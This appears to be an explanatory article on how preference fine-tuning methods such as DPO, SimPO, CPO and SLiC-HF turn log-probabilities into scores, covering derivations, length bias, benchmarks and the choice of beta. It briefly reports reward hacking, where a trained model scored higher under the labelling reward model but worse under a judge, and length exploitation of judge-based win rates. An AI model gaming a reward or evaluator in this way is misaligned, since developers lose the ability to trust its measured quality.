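# Total, per-token and reference-relative log-probabilities as scores in preference fine-tuning

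## How a preference loss turns probabilities into scores

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. It uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which a human or another model judged better (the chosen response) than the other (the rejected response). Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. To do this by gradient descent, developers need a single number for each response, called its score, and a loss that falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's.

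The most popular methods since 2023 compute the score from the probability that the language model assigns to the response. They differ in whether they use the total log-probability or its average per token, and in whether they measure it against an earlier copy of the model. These choices affect which pairs produce a large loss, and they can affect how long the finished model's answers are.

### The probability of a response

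A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y with n tokens is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the model and comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.37 each give about 6.6 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Software therefore works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The natural logarithm of 0.37 is about −1, so the same response has a log-probability of about −100.

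No probability exceeds 1, so no term in the sum is positive, and adding a token to a text can never raise its total log-probability. In ordinary prose, a 300-token answer usually has a lower total than a 100-token answer because it has 200 extra negative terms. A longer text can still have the higher total if its tokens are predictable enough, as in boilerplate.

Dividing the sum by n removes most of this effect. Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024) point out in *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* that averaging amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An average of −0.9 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.41, whether the response has twenty tokens or two thousand. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that the normalised quantity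 is no longer strictly a probability, so a proof that starts from probabilities of whole responses does not automatically apply to it.

### From comparisons to a loss

Before preference training, a model normally goes through supervised fine-tuning. Developers give it prompts with good responses and minimise −log π(y | x), which raises the probability of those responses. This loss doesn't mark any response as worse than another. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) describes this limit in machine translation, where supervised training could teach a model to imitate the reference translations, some of them flawed, but not to reject a translation that was nearly right. Comparisons show the model which of two responses is worse, and people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write an expert one.

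The standard way to turn comparisons into mathematics is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ depends on the gap:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A reward gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, and any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, adds that the Bradley–Terry model also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should usually beat C. Real judgments violate this when different qualities decide different comparisons, and annotators also disagree with one another. Most of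 the losses below still use Bradley–Terry.

Put a computed score in place of the hidden reward, maximise the likelihood of the recorded choices, and the result is the logistic pair loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0, the loss is log 2, or 0.693. At +2, it is 0.127, so the loss on that pair can't fall much further. At a large negative margin, the loss is roughly the margin with its sign reversed, so a margin of −8 gives a loss of almost exactly 8.

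The reference model comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older way of using comparisons. There, developers first fit a separate reward model with the pair loss above. They then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model, usually as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from the model being trained. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty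 the language model may collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

The same paper introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. In the best solution to the objective above, a response's reward is a multiple of the log-ratio of π to π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can train π directly on the preference data.

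### The four scores

DPO's log-ratio requires running a second model, the reference, or at least storing its outputs. Xu and colleagues removed the reference to save memory and time. Their loss, CPO, uses the plain log-probability of each response in the pair loss and adds a supervised term on the chosen response. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) had already trained on the plain log-probability, but with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the margin passes a fixed threshold. The shape of the loss and the score can be chosen separately, but comparisons between named methods often change both at once.

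*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), short for Simple Preference Optimization, also uses no reference model, but it divides each response's log-probability by the response's length. It subtracts a target margin γ inside the σ, so the aim is for the chosen response to outscore the rejected one by at least γ. Dividing DPO's log-ratio by length gives length-normalised DPO, which *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, uses for its final preference training.

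In the table, n is the number of tokens in the response y, and the prompt is left out of the notation.

| Score | Formula | Best-known loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | β log π(y) | CPO |
| Averaged score | (β / n) log π(y) | SimPO |
| Ratio score | β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] | DPO |
| Averaged ratio score | (β / n) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] | Length-normalised DPO |

β has a slightly different meaning in different rows. In DPO, it comes from the coefficient on the KL penalty and keeps that meaning at the optimum. SimPO has no KL penalty, so β only scales the difference between two average per-token log-probabilities.

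### One pair through all four

A chosen response of 200 tokens might have log-probabilities averaging −0.9, and a rejected response of 100 tokens might average −1.0. Per token, the model already gives the chosen response a slightly higher probability, but the chosen response has the lower total log-probability, −180 compared with −100. The reference model here is a copy of the starting model, as it normally is.

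With β = 0.1, the total scores are −18 for the chosen response and −10 for the rejected one, a margin of −8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this margin implies a 0.03% chance that a judge would prefer the chosen response. With β = 2, the averaged scores are −1.8 and −2.0, a margin of +0.2. Both ratio scores start at 0 because the model and its copy assign every response the same probability, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

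Suppose training then raises the log-probability of each token in the chosen response by 0.02 and lowers that of each token in the rejected response by 0.01. The sums become −176 and −101, and the averages become −0.88 and −1.01.

| Score | β | Margin before | Margin after | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.1 | −8 | −7.5 | 8.000 | 7.501 |
| Averaged | 2 | +0.2 | +0.26 | 0.598 | 0.572 |
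| Ratio | 0.1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Averaged ratio | 5 | 0 | +0.15 | 0.693 | 0.621 |

The change raises the margin by 0.5 under both the total score and the ratio score, because the reference model's probabilities are fixed. The ratio margin starts at zero and rises to 0.5, while the total margin starts far below zero and stays there. If the rejected response's probability didn't change, the chosen tokens would have to gain an average of 0.4 each in log-probability to bring the total margin up to zero, which would raise their typical probability from 0.41 to 0.61.

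Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities cancels the length gap at the start of training, but length still affects the score afterwards. Of the 0.5 that the ratio score gains, 0.4 comes from the chosen response and 0.1 from the rejected one. The chosen response contributes four times as much because it has twice as many tokens and their log-probabilities changed twice as much. Averaging removes the effect of the number of tokens, so under the averaged scores the chosen response contributes only twice as much.

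Subtracting SimPO's γ would change the second row. With γ = 1, the middle of the 0.5 to 1.5 range that Meng and colleagues recommend, the pair would start at −0.8 instead of +0.2, with a loss of 1.17.

The example also explains why useful values of β differ so much. Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO. The final runs in *Tulu 3* use 5 for length-normalised DPO, against 0.1 for the ordinary DPO run in the same report's comparison of methods. In this example, the larger values have a weaker effect per token. With β = 0.1 on a sum, raising one token's log-probability by 1 adds 0.1 to the score. With β = 5 on an average, the same change adds 5/200, or 0.025, in the chosen response and 0.05 in the rejected one. The two settings match only for a response of 50 tokens. Using β = 0.1 with the averaged score would give this pair a starting margin of 0.01, and training would hardly change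 the loss.

### The usual data and tests

Much of the evidence about these scores comes from one dataset and two benchmarks. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then graded every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The answers average 305 tokens. At a log-probability of about −1 per token, making an average answer 10% longer lowers its summed log-probability by about 30, which lowers its total score by about 3 at β = 0.1.

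UltraFeedback has four graded answers per prompt, so it had to be converted into pairs for use with a pairwise loss. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) credits the conversion to Tunstall and colleagues, who did it in 2023 for the Zephyr model. They used the highest-graded answer as the chosen response and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected response. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs after the conversion.

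All those answers come from other models, so some experiments keep only the prompts and generate new answers. In their tests on instruction-tuned models, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the model they were about to train, then used a small ranking model to pick the best and the worst. Results can differ between the two kinds of data.

AlpacaEval 2 is a set of 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, outputting the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. This win rate heavily favors longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers fell from 50% to 22.9% when it was told to be concise, and rose to 64.3% when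 it was told to give as much detail as possible.

They propose a length-controlled win rate. They fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate the model would have had with answers as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the baseline's own win rate varies less, from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, rises from 0.94 to 0.98.

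The correction is only partial, since an older GPT-4 version still scores 21.6% when told to be concise and 33.8% when told to be detailed. Some of that difference may reflect better answers, because a very short answer can leave out things the user needed. But the 12.2-point difference is about twice the largest lead over DPO (6.4 points) that Meng and colleagues report for SimPO on this benchmark.

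Two methods can rank differently depending on whether the win rate is raw or length-controlled. In Meng and colleagues' runs on Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO has a higher raw win rate than DPO (28.8% to 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (23.8% to 26.8%).

Arena-Hard is a harder test with 500 prompts. To build it, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, took 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo grade them for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and sampled from the topics with the best grades. A judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the two answers the second time. Meng and colleagues report the win rate without correcting for length, so a method may score higher on Arena-Hard just because it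 makes answers longer.

GPT-4 models graded the training data and also judge the tests, so a higher win rate shows closer agreement with GPT-4's preferences. The correlations with human votes come from ranking dozens of quite different models, so they are weaker evidence for comparing two fine-tuned versions of the same model.

In a paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Gorbatovski and colleagues still train on UltraFeedback and test on both benchmarks. But OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4-0314, and October 23, 2026 as the later of two dates for the GPT-4 Turbo version used by AlpacaEval 2. Stored baseline answers remain usable, but a new method now generally needs a different judge, so its win rates are not directly comparable with the 2024 figures.

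## The total log-probability of a response

With the total score, β log π(y | x), the logistic pair loss becomes

loss = −log σ(β log π(chosen) − β log π(rejected))

This is the bare loss, which uses only one model and one pair. Richardson and colleagues show that many other preference losses consist of the same chosen-to-rejected log-ratio plus extra terms. DPO, for example, subtracts the reference model's log-ratio for the pair. The two best-known methods that use the total score, SLiC-HF and CPO, add a supervised term instead.

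### SLiC-HF and CPO

Zhao and colleagues developed SLiC-HF for summarising Reddit posts. Its loss is

max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ log π(target)

The first part is the hinge loss, with its threshold δ set to 1. The second part is a supervised loss with weight λ. Its target is either the human-written summary from the supervised training data or the best of several summaries sampled from the model, so it may differ from the chosen response of the pair. The two targets gave similar results.

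Zhao and colleagues tried two sources of pairs. The first was 64,000 human comparisons of summaries written by other models. Training on these lowered the loss as expected, but the trained model's summaries kept getting longer. At the checkpoint that a separate ranking model favored, they averaged 41 words, against 24 for the supervised model and 27 for the human-written summaries. For the second source, the model being trained wrote eight summaries of each post and the ranking model ordered them. With these pairs, the length settled at about 38 words. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it kept growing with the first source because the other models' summaries were too unlike the model's own.

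In a four-way comparison on 100 posts, human raters picked the SLiC-HF summary 73% of the time. They also preferred SLiC-HF summaries to those from a larger model trained with reinforcement learning, 66% to 34%. However, the SLiC-HF summaries were longer (37 words to 33), and at similar lengths the two models did about equally well.

Xu and colleagues designed CPO for translation, adding −log π(chosen) to the bare loss with a weight of 1. For each source sentence, they collected a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA, the 13-billion-parameter model they were about to train. Two grading models scored all three, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected responses. With β = 0.1 and about 22,000 pairs, ALMA's average grade for translations out of English rose from 82.7 to 85.7 on KIWI-XXL, one of the two grading models. GPT-4 scored 83.8. Because KIWI-XXL had helped to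 pick the pairs, Xu and colleagues also asked bilingual raters to score English translations of 400 Chinese sentences. The average score rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6.

The CPO paper justifies dropping the reference model with a theorem that the loss without it is, up to a constant, an upper bound on DPO's loss. But the proof assumes an ideal reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 1, and so the rejected response a probability of 0, while DPO normally uses the supervised model. In that limit the bound reduces to log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) ≥ −m, where m is the margin, and this holds for every m. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect CPO to behave like ordinary DPO.

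### What the supervised term prevents

The bare loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose the chosen response goes from −180 to −280 and the rejected one from −100 to −300. With β = 0.1, the margin improves from −8 to +2 and the loss drops from 8.0 to 0.13, although the chosen response is now e¹⁰⁰ times less likely. The lost probability has moved to texts outside the pair, which may be good or gibberish. CPO's supervised term would rise by 100 in this case, far more than the bare loss falls.

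Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, analyzed the same problem in robot control, where the score is a discounted sum of the log-probabilities of a robot's actions. They showed that with limited data many policies reach the same minimum loss, and some of them give high probability to actions that are not in the data. They therefore multiply the rejected sequence's sum by a factor between 0 and 1. Raising both sums by the same amount then lowers the loss slightly, which favors policies that stay close to the recorded behavior.

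In CPO, removing either the supervised term or the preference term made translations worse. Xu and colleagues also added the supervised term to DPO, which helps to separate its effect from that of the score:

| Training loss | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| DPO + supervised term | 84.74 | 82.42 |
| CPO (total score + supervised term) | 85.74 | 82.43 |

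In translation out of English, the supervised term accounts for 2.7 points of CPO's 3.7-point lead over DPO on KIWI-XXL. In translation into English, it accounts for nearly all of the lead. Most of CPO's advantage over DPO in this experiment therefore had little to do with scoring responses by their total log-probability.

The weights in the published formula make this less surprising. The supervised term pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of 1, while the preference term's weight cannot exceed β, which is 0.1. Averaging the supervised term over tokens, as supervised training software often does, would divide that term's weight by the response's length.

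The term may not always be necessary. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) drops it from SLiC's hinge loss because it brought no significant improvement. Those runs kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate under a reward model, and this early stopping may have given some of the same protection as the term.

### Reward plus entropy

DPO's loss comes from an objective with a reward and a KL penalty. The bare loss has a similar origin, as Yixin Liu and colleagues proved in July 2024 in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. The objective in this case is to maximise

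average reward + β × H(π)

where H, the entropy, is the average of −log π(y | x) over responses sampled from the model. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many responses and zero when it always gives the same one.

For a fixed prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log π(y | x). Define a model π* by

π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

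r(x, y) = β log π*(y | x) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second part depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π*, so π* is the best model. The reward is the total score plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving the bare loss.

Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and it is older than language-model training. Hejna and colleagues used it in 2023 to derive their loss for sequences of actions. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, applied the equivalence to SimPO. They stress that the derivation yields only the plain log-probability, and that SimPO's division by length and its target margin are practical additions. They expect severe length exploitation without the division.

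The entropy bonus can also be read as a KL penalty. If a reference model gave each of N possible responses probability 1/N, the KL divergence of π from it would be log N − H(π). Since log N is constant, penalising this divergence is the same as rewarding entropy. The bare loss is therefore DPO with a uniform reference.

### Why a uniform reference suits text badly

A uniform distribution over strings of tokens requires a maximum length, because without one there are infinitely many strings. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, there are 32,000 times as many strings of 1,000 tokens as of 999. More than 99.99% of all strings therefore have the maximum length, and almost all of those are gibberish. A supervised model used as the reference instead favors fluent answers of ordinary length.

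Low rewards could rule out the gibberish, but the preference for length would remain. If a model's tokens have an average log-probability of −1, each extra token adds about 1 to the entropy. At β = 0.1, another 100 tokens would add about 10 to the objective. A reward gap of 10 corresponds to a judge preferring one answer 99.995% of the time, so the bonus for length could outweigh almost any loss of quality. With an ordinary KL penalty, extra tokens bring no such bonus, and they add nothing to the penalty where the model and its reference agree. Çağatan and Akgün make the same point about entropy, and divided the bonus by response length in their online experiments.

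At the optimum, two equally good answers have equal probability, whatever their lengths. A normal starting model, however, usually gives a longer text a lower total score. If it averages a log-probability of −1 per token, a 100-token answer is e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as a 200-token one. To reach the optimum, training would have to make long answers enormously more likely than they were.

### How length changes the weight of a pair

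The gradient of the logistic loss contains a factor σ(−margin), which scales each pair's contribution to the update. This factor is close to 1 when the chosen response scores far below the rejected one and close to 0 when it scores far above. The table assumes β = 0.1 and an average log-probability of −1 per token in both responses.

| Chosen response compared with rejected | Starting margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
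|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens longer | −10 | 10.00 | 0.99995 |
| 10 tokens longer | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Same length | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 10 tokens shorter | +1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 100 tokens shorter | +10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The two responses in each row are equally good per token, but the top row's pair has about 22,000 times the gradient weight of the bottom row's. If a dataset contained equal numbers of both kinds of pair, early training would still push almost entirely towards the longer answers. With SLiC-HF's hinge loss, the bottom pair would contribute nothing to the preference term.

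Liu and colleagues found that a supervised Mistral model gave the chosen response the higher total probability in only 43.5% of UltraFeedback validation pairs, so most pairs began with a negative margin.

Changing β doesn't solve this. At β = 0.001, a difference of 100 tokens shifts the margin by only 0.1, so all pairs start with weights near 0.5. But training then increases the margins of pairs the model already ranks correctly almost as strongly as those of pairs it misranks. A large β gives misranked pairs nearly full weight and the others almost none.

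### The total score against scores with a reference

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* gives an early comparison of the total score and the ratio score, training a 770-million-parameter model with the hinge loss on each and changing only the score. On human-labelled pairs from the Reddit summarisation data, a language-model judge preferred the total-score model's summaries to the supervised targets 60.5% of the time, against 66.6% for the ratio-score model. On dialogue data from Anthropic, the figures were 15.7% and 22.9%. With the paper's best way of sampling new pairs, the gap shrank to 1.6 points in summarisation but was still 6 points in dialogue.

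On the summaries, the total score did better according to the reward model that labelled the sampled pairs, but worse according to the judge. The paper calls this reward hacking. The test used the same scale, 0.05, for all its losses. A scale tuned for the total score might have narrowed the gaps.

Liu and colleagues tuned β separately for each score. They started from the supervised Mistral-7B model behind Zephyr and trained it on UltraFeedback with the logistic loss and no supervised term. Alongside the total score and the ratio score, they tested a likelihood-based score built on how probable the prompt is given the response. By Bayes' theorem, this amounts to

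β log [π(y | x) / p(y)]

where p(y) is the supervised model's probability for the response when it doesn't see the prompt. The win rates below are length-controlled results on AlpacaEval 2. "Ranked correctly" is the share of validation pairs in which the chosen response has the higher total probability.

| Score | Best β | Win rate | Ranked correctly | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | – | 7.57% | 43.5% | 205 |
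| Ratio (DPO) | 0.01 | 16.25% | 60.5% | 359 |
| Total | 100 | 12.84% | 69.7% | 745 |
| Likelihood-based | 0.01 | 13.63% | 60.2% | 389 |

The paper gives no unit for length, but it is probably tokens. The total score improved on the supervised model, but its answers were about twice as long as DPO's and had a lower win rate. DPO's win rate was also above 12.84% at four of the five β values that Liu and colleagues tried. Like DPO, the likelihood-based score subtracts a log-probability that grows in size with the response, and its answers stayed near DPO's length. This suggests that leaving out this subtraction caused much of the total score's extra length, though the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

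The total score ranked the most pairs correctly, as expected from a loss that directly trains that ranking, but this did not lead to better answers.

Its best β is ten thousand times DPO's. Liu and colleagues think the stronger entropy bonus helps prevent degenerate output. The shape of the loss may be another reason. At β = 100, a lead of 1 in log-probability gives a margin of 100, so the loss on a pair practically vanishes as soon as the model ranks it correctly, and training stops pushing the two probabilities further apart.

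Liu and colleagues looked for the source of the extra length in the end-of-sequence token, which a model produces when it stops writing. Averaged over several values of β, the total score led to more extreme probabilities for this token than DPO did, but to a smaller difference between the ends of chosen and rejected responses. So it changed how readily the model stops in general, but did less to teach it which responses should end where they do. They link the long outputs to this general change. Raising the probability of a long response may contribute, because making the text more likely to continue at each token makes it less likely to stop there.

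One of their examples is a request for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread. The model trained with the total score added six combinations of toppings, a note on alternative flours and a paragraph of good wishes.

### Where developers still use the total score

Since these runs had no supervised term, they don't show how CPO would have performed. CPO remains in use, especially for translation. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) adopts its loss unchanged, with summed log-probabilities and the supervised term, for pairs of translations made under the same conditions. *InPars+* (2025) uses CPO in generating synthetic data to train search systems, and *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) tries it on dialogue with a small language model.

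The total score suits translation because the source sentence largely determines the length of the answer. If one translation has 33 tokens and the other 30, the difference shifts the starting margin by about 0.3 at β = 0.1, and the gradient weight is between 0.43 and 0.57 whichever translation is chosen. Xu and colleagues don't report the lengths of their pairs, so it is an inference that similar lengths explain CPO's success. Hejna and colleagues avoided length differences in their robot experiments by cutting every sequence to 64 steps.

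Having short answers does not by itself stop a model's responses from growing longer. Reddit summaries are only a few dozen words long, but SLiC-HF still made them more than 50% longer, because a summary can always include one more detail.

Some developers have modified the loss even where lengths are similar. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) uses ARPO, a variant of CPO that penalizes a rejected response less when it is only marginally worse than the chosen one. It also mixes in SimPO's loss, which divides each response's log-probability by its length.

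## The log-ratio to a frozen reference model

The ratio score is β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. When the reference is a copy of the starting model, responses that training has made more likely have a positive score, and those it has made less likely have a negative one. DPO puts this score into the logistic pair loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

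Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss from the RLHF objective. The steps are the same as for the entropy bonus, except that the reference is a language model instead of a uniform distribution.

### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average, over responses sampled from π, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Define a model π* by multiplying each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

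π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all responses. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

As before, substituting this into the objective leaves β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*), so π* is the best model.

Computing Z(x) is impractical because the sum covers every possible response. But β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula:

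P(chosen preferred) = σ(β log [π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

Putting the model being trained in place of the unknown π*, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices, gives the DPO loss.

A prompt with only three possible answers shows what the optimum looks like. Here β is 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Ratio score |
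|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

The ratio scores are exactly 1 apart, like the rewards. Each is lower than its reward by log Z, which is 0.77. With β = 0.5, the penalty would be weaker and answer C would have a probability of 0.66.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how well DPO optimises this objective by training GPT-2-large to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure reward as well as KL divergence. At every level of divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's reward. In a second test, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's.

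### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that judges' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that β is positive, and that the reference gives every response a probability above zero, as language models normally do. Using a log-ratio as the reward loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a term that depends only on the prompt turns any reward function into a log-ratio, and that only one such term works for each function.

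The other assumptions are harder to meet. The derivation allows π to be any distribution over responses, but a neural network computes all its response probabilities from the same parameters, so raising one changes others. The derivation also needs comparisons that cover the responses that matter. Rafailov and colleagues therefore describe a procedure in which people compare responses generated by the reference model. If the model that generated the responses isn't available, they first fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses. Most UltraFeedback experiments use responses from other models, so they are further from the conditions the theory assumes.

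A typical dataset also has only one verdict per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as its margin grows, so a flexible enough model would approach the lowest loss only as the margins went to infinity, whatever the value of β. In practice, training ends after a few passes over the data, long before that. (IPO, a later loss, gives the margin a finite target.)

### A separate margin for every pair

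Splitting the logarithms in the DPO loss and regrouping them gives

ratio margin = β [log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] − β [log π_ref(chosen) − log π_ref(rejected)]

The first part is the margin under the total score. The second part depends only on the frozen reference, so it is constant for each pair, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) also points out. DPO is therefore the bare loss with a separate target margin for each pair, whereas SimPO uses the same target margin, γ, for all pairs.

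In the earlier example, the chosen response had a log-probability of −180 and the rejected one had −100, so the reference's margin is −8 at β = 0.1. Subtracting it brings the pair's starting margin to 0.

Every pair starts with a margin of 0, so all pairs begin with a gradient weight of 0.5, whatever their lengths. The weights spread out as training changes the margins. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

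As the earlier example showed, length affects the ratio score again once training has changed the model. If the log-probabilities of a response's n tokens have risen by an average of d, its score is βnd, which depends on length unless d is zero. Length affects the size of the updates even at the first step, because the gradient of a response's log-probability is a sum over tokens.

Meng and colleagues measured how strongly a response's average log-probability correlated with its length on held-out data. The rank correlation was 0.82 for a model trained with the total score and a target margin, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The reference therefore seems to offset part of the length effect. However, the correlation doesn't predict how long a model's own answers will be, since DPO's were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter.

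### How strong the penalty should be

Early DPO models such as Zephyr and Tulu 2 used β = 0.1. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu and colleagues varied β for the supervised versions of both models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback for three epochs and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

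| β | Mistral (Zephyr's starting model) | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57% | 8.50% |
| 0.1 | 14.03% | 9.38% |
| 0.05 | 13.29% | 9.96% |
| 0.02 | 16.06% | 10.46% |
| 0.01 | 16.25% | 7.86% |
| 0.005 | 12.36% | degenerate output |

The best value was 0.02 for Tulu 2 and 0.01 for Mistral, though Mistral did almost as well at 0.02. At 0.01, Tulu 2 was already worse than before DPO. Mistral's dip at 0.05 suggests that differences of about a point may be noise, but the drop at 0.005 is larger than that.

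A smaller β lets the model move further before the loss on a pair becomes small. The loss is 0.127 at a ratio margin of 2. To reach that margin, the log-probability gap between the two responses must change by 20 at β = 0.1, by 200 at β = 0.01, and by 400 at β = 0.005.

Liu and colleagues averaged this change in log-probability for each token in the vocabulary. Most tokens changed little, but at low β a few changed enormously, and the end-of-sequence token fell the most. A fall of 10 makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it doesn't prevent such large changes in a few tokens. They think these extremes make training unstable.

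β also affects the size of each update. If Δ is the change in the log-probability gap since the start of training, the gradient of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), so a smaller β shrinks the gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models training on a pair as finished once the gradient's size falls below some small value τ. For β above 2τ, this happens at

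Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1)

This Δ is largest when β is about 4.6τ. At higher values the penalty limits how far the model moves, and below 2τ the gradient is too small for the model to move at all. When Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B with plain stochastic gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, the model's KL divergence from the reference was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still smaller values of β the model stayed close to its starting point. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW hide much of this effect until β is very small.

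The β values Liu and colleagues used are probably above the peak, since lowering β produced larger changes in token probabilities. But the best β depends on the learning rate and length of training as well as the model. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tuned β and the learning rate for four newer models, training for one epoch. The best β was 0.005 for the two models with only supervised fine-tuning, and 0.01 and 0.05 for the two instruction-tuned models. At 0.005, the lowest value they tried, both supervised models improved on their starting win rates instead of degenerating. These results support using a β below 0.1, but not a fixed lower limit.

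### Ranking by ratio and ranking by probability

A model trained with DPO can give the chosen response the higher ratio score and still give the rejected response the higher probability. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most of the preference-trained models they tested gave the chosen response the higher probability for fewer than 60% of pairs on common datasets. On one validation set, Zephyr ranked the chosen response higher for 42% of pairs by total log-probability and 54% by average log-probability per token.

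Liu and colleagues measured both kinds of ranking on UltraFeedback validation pairs:

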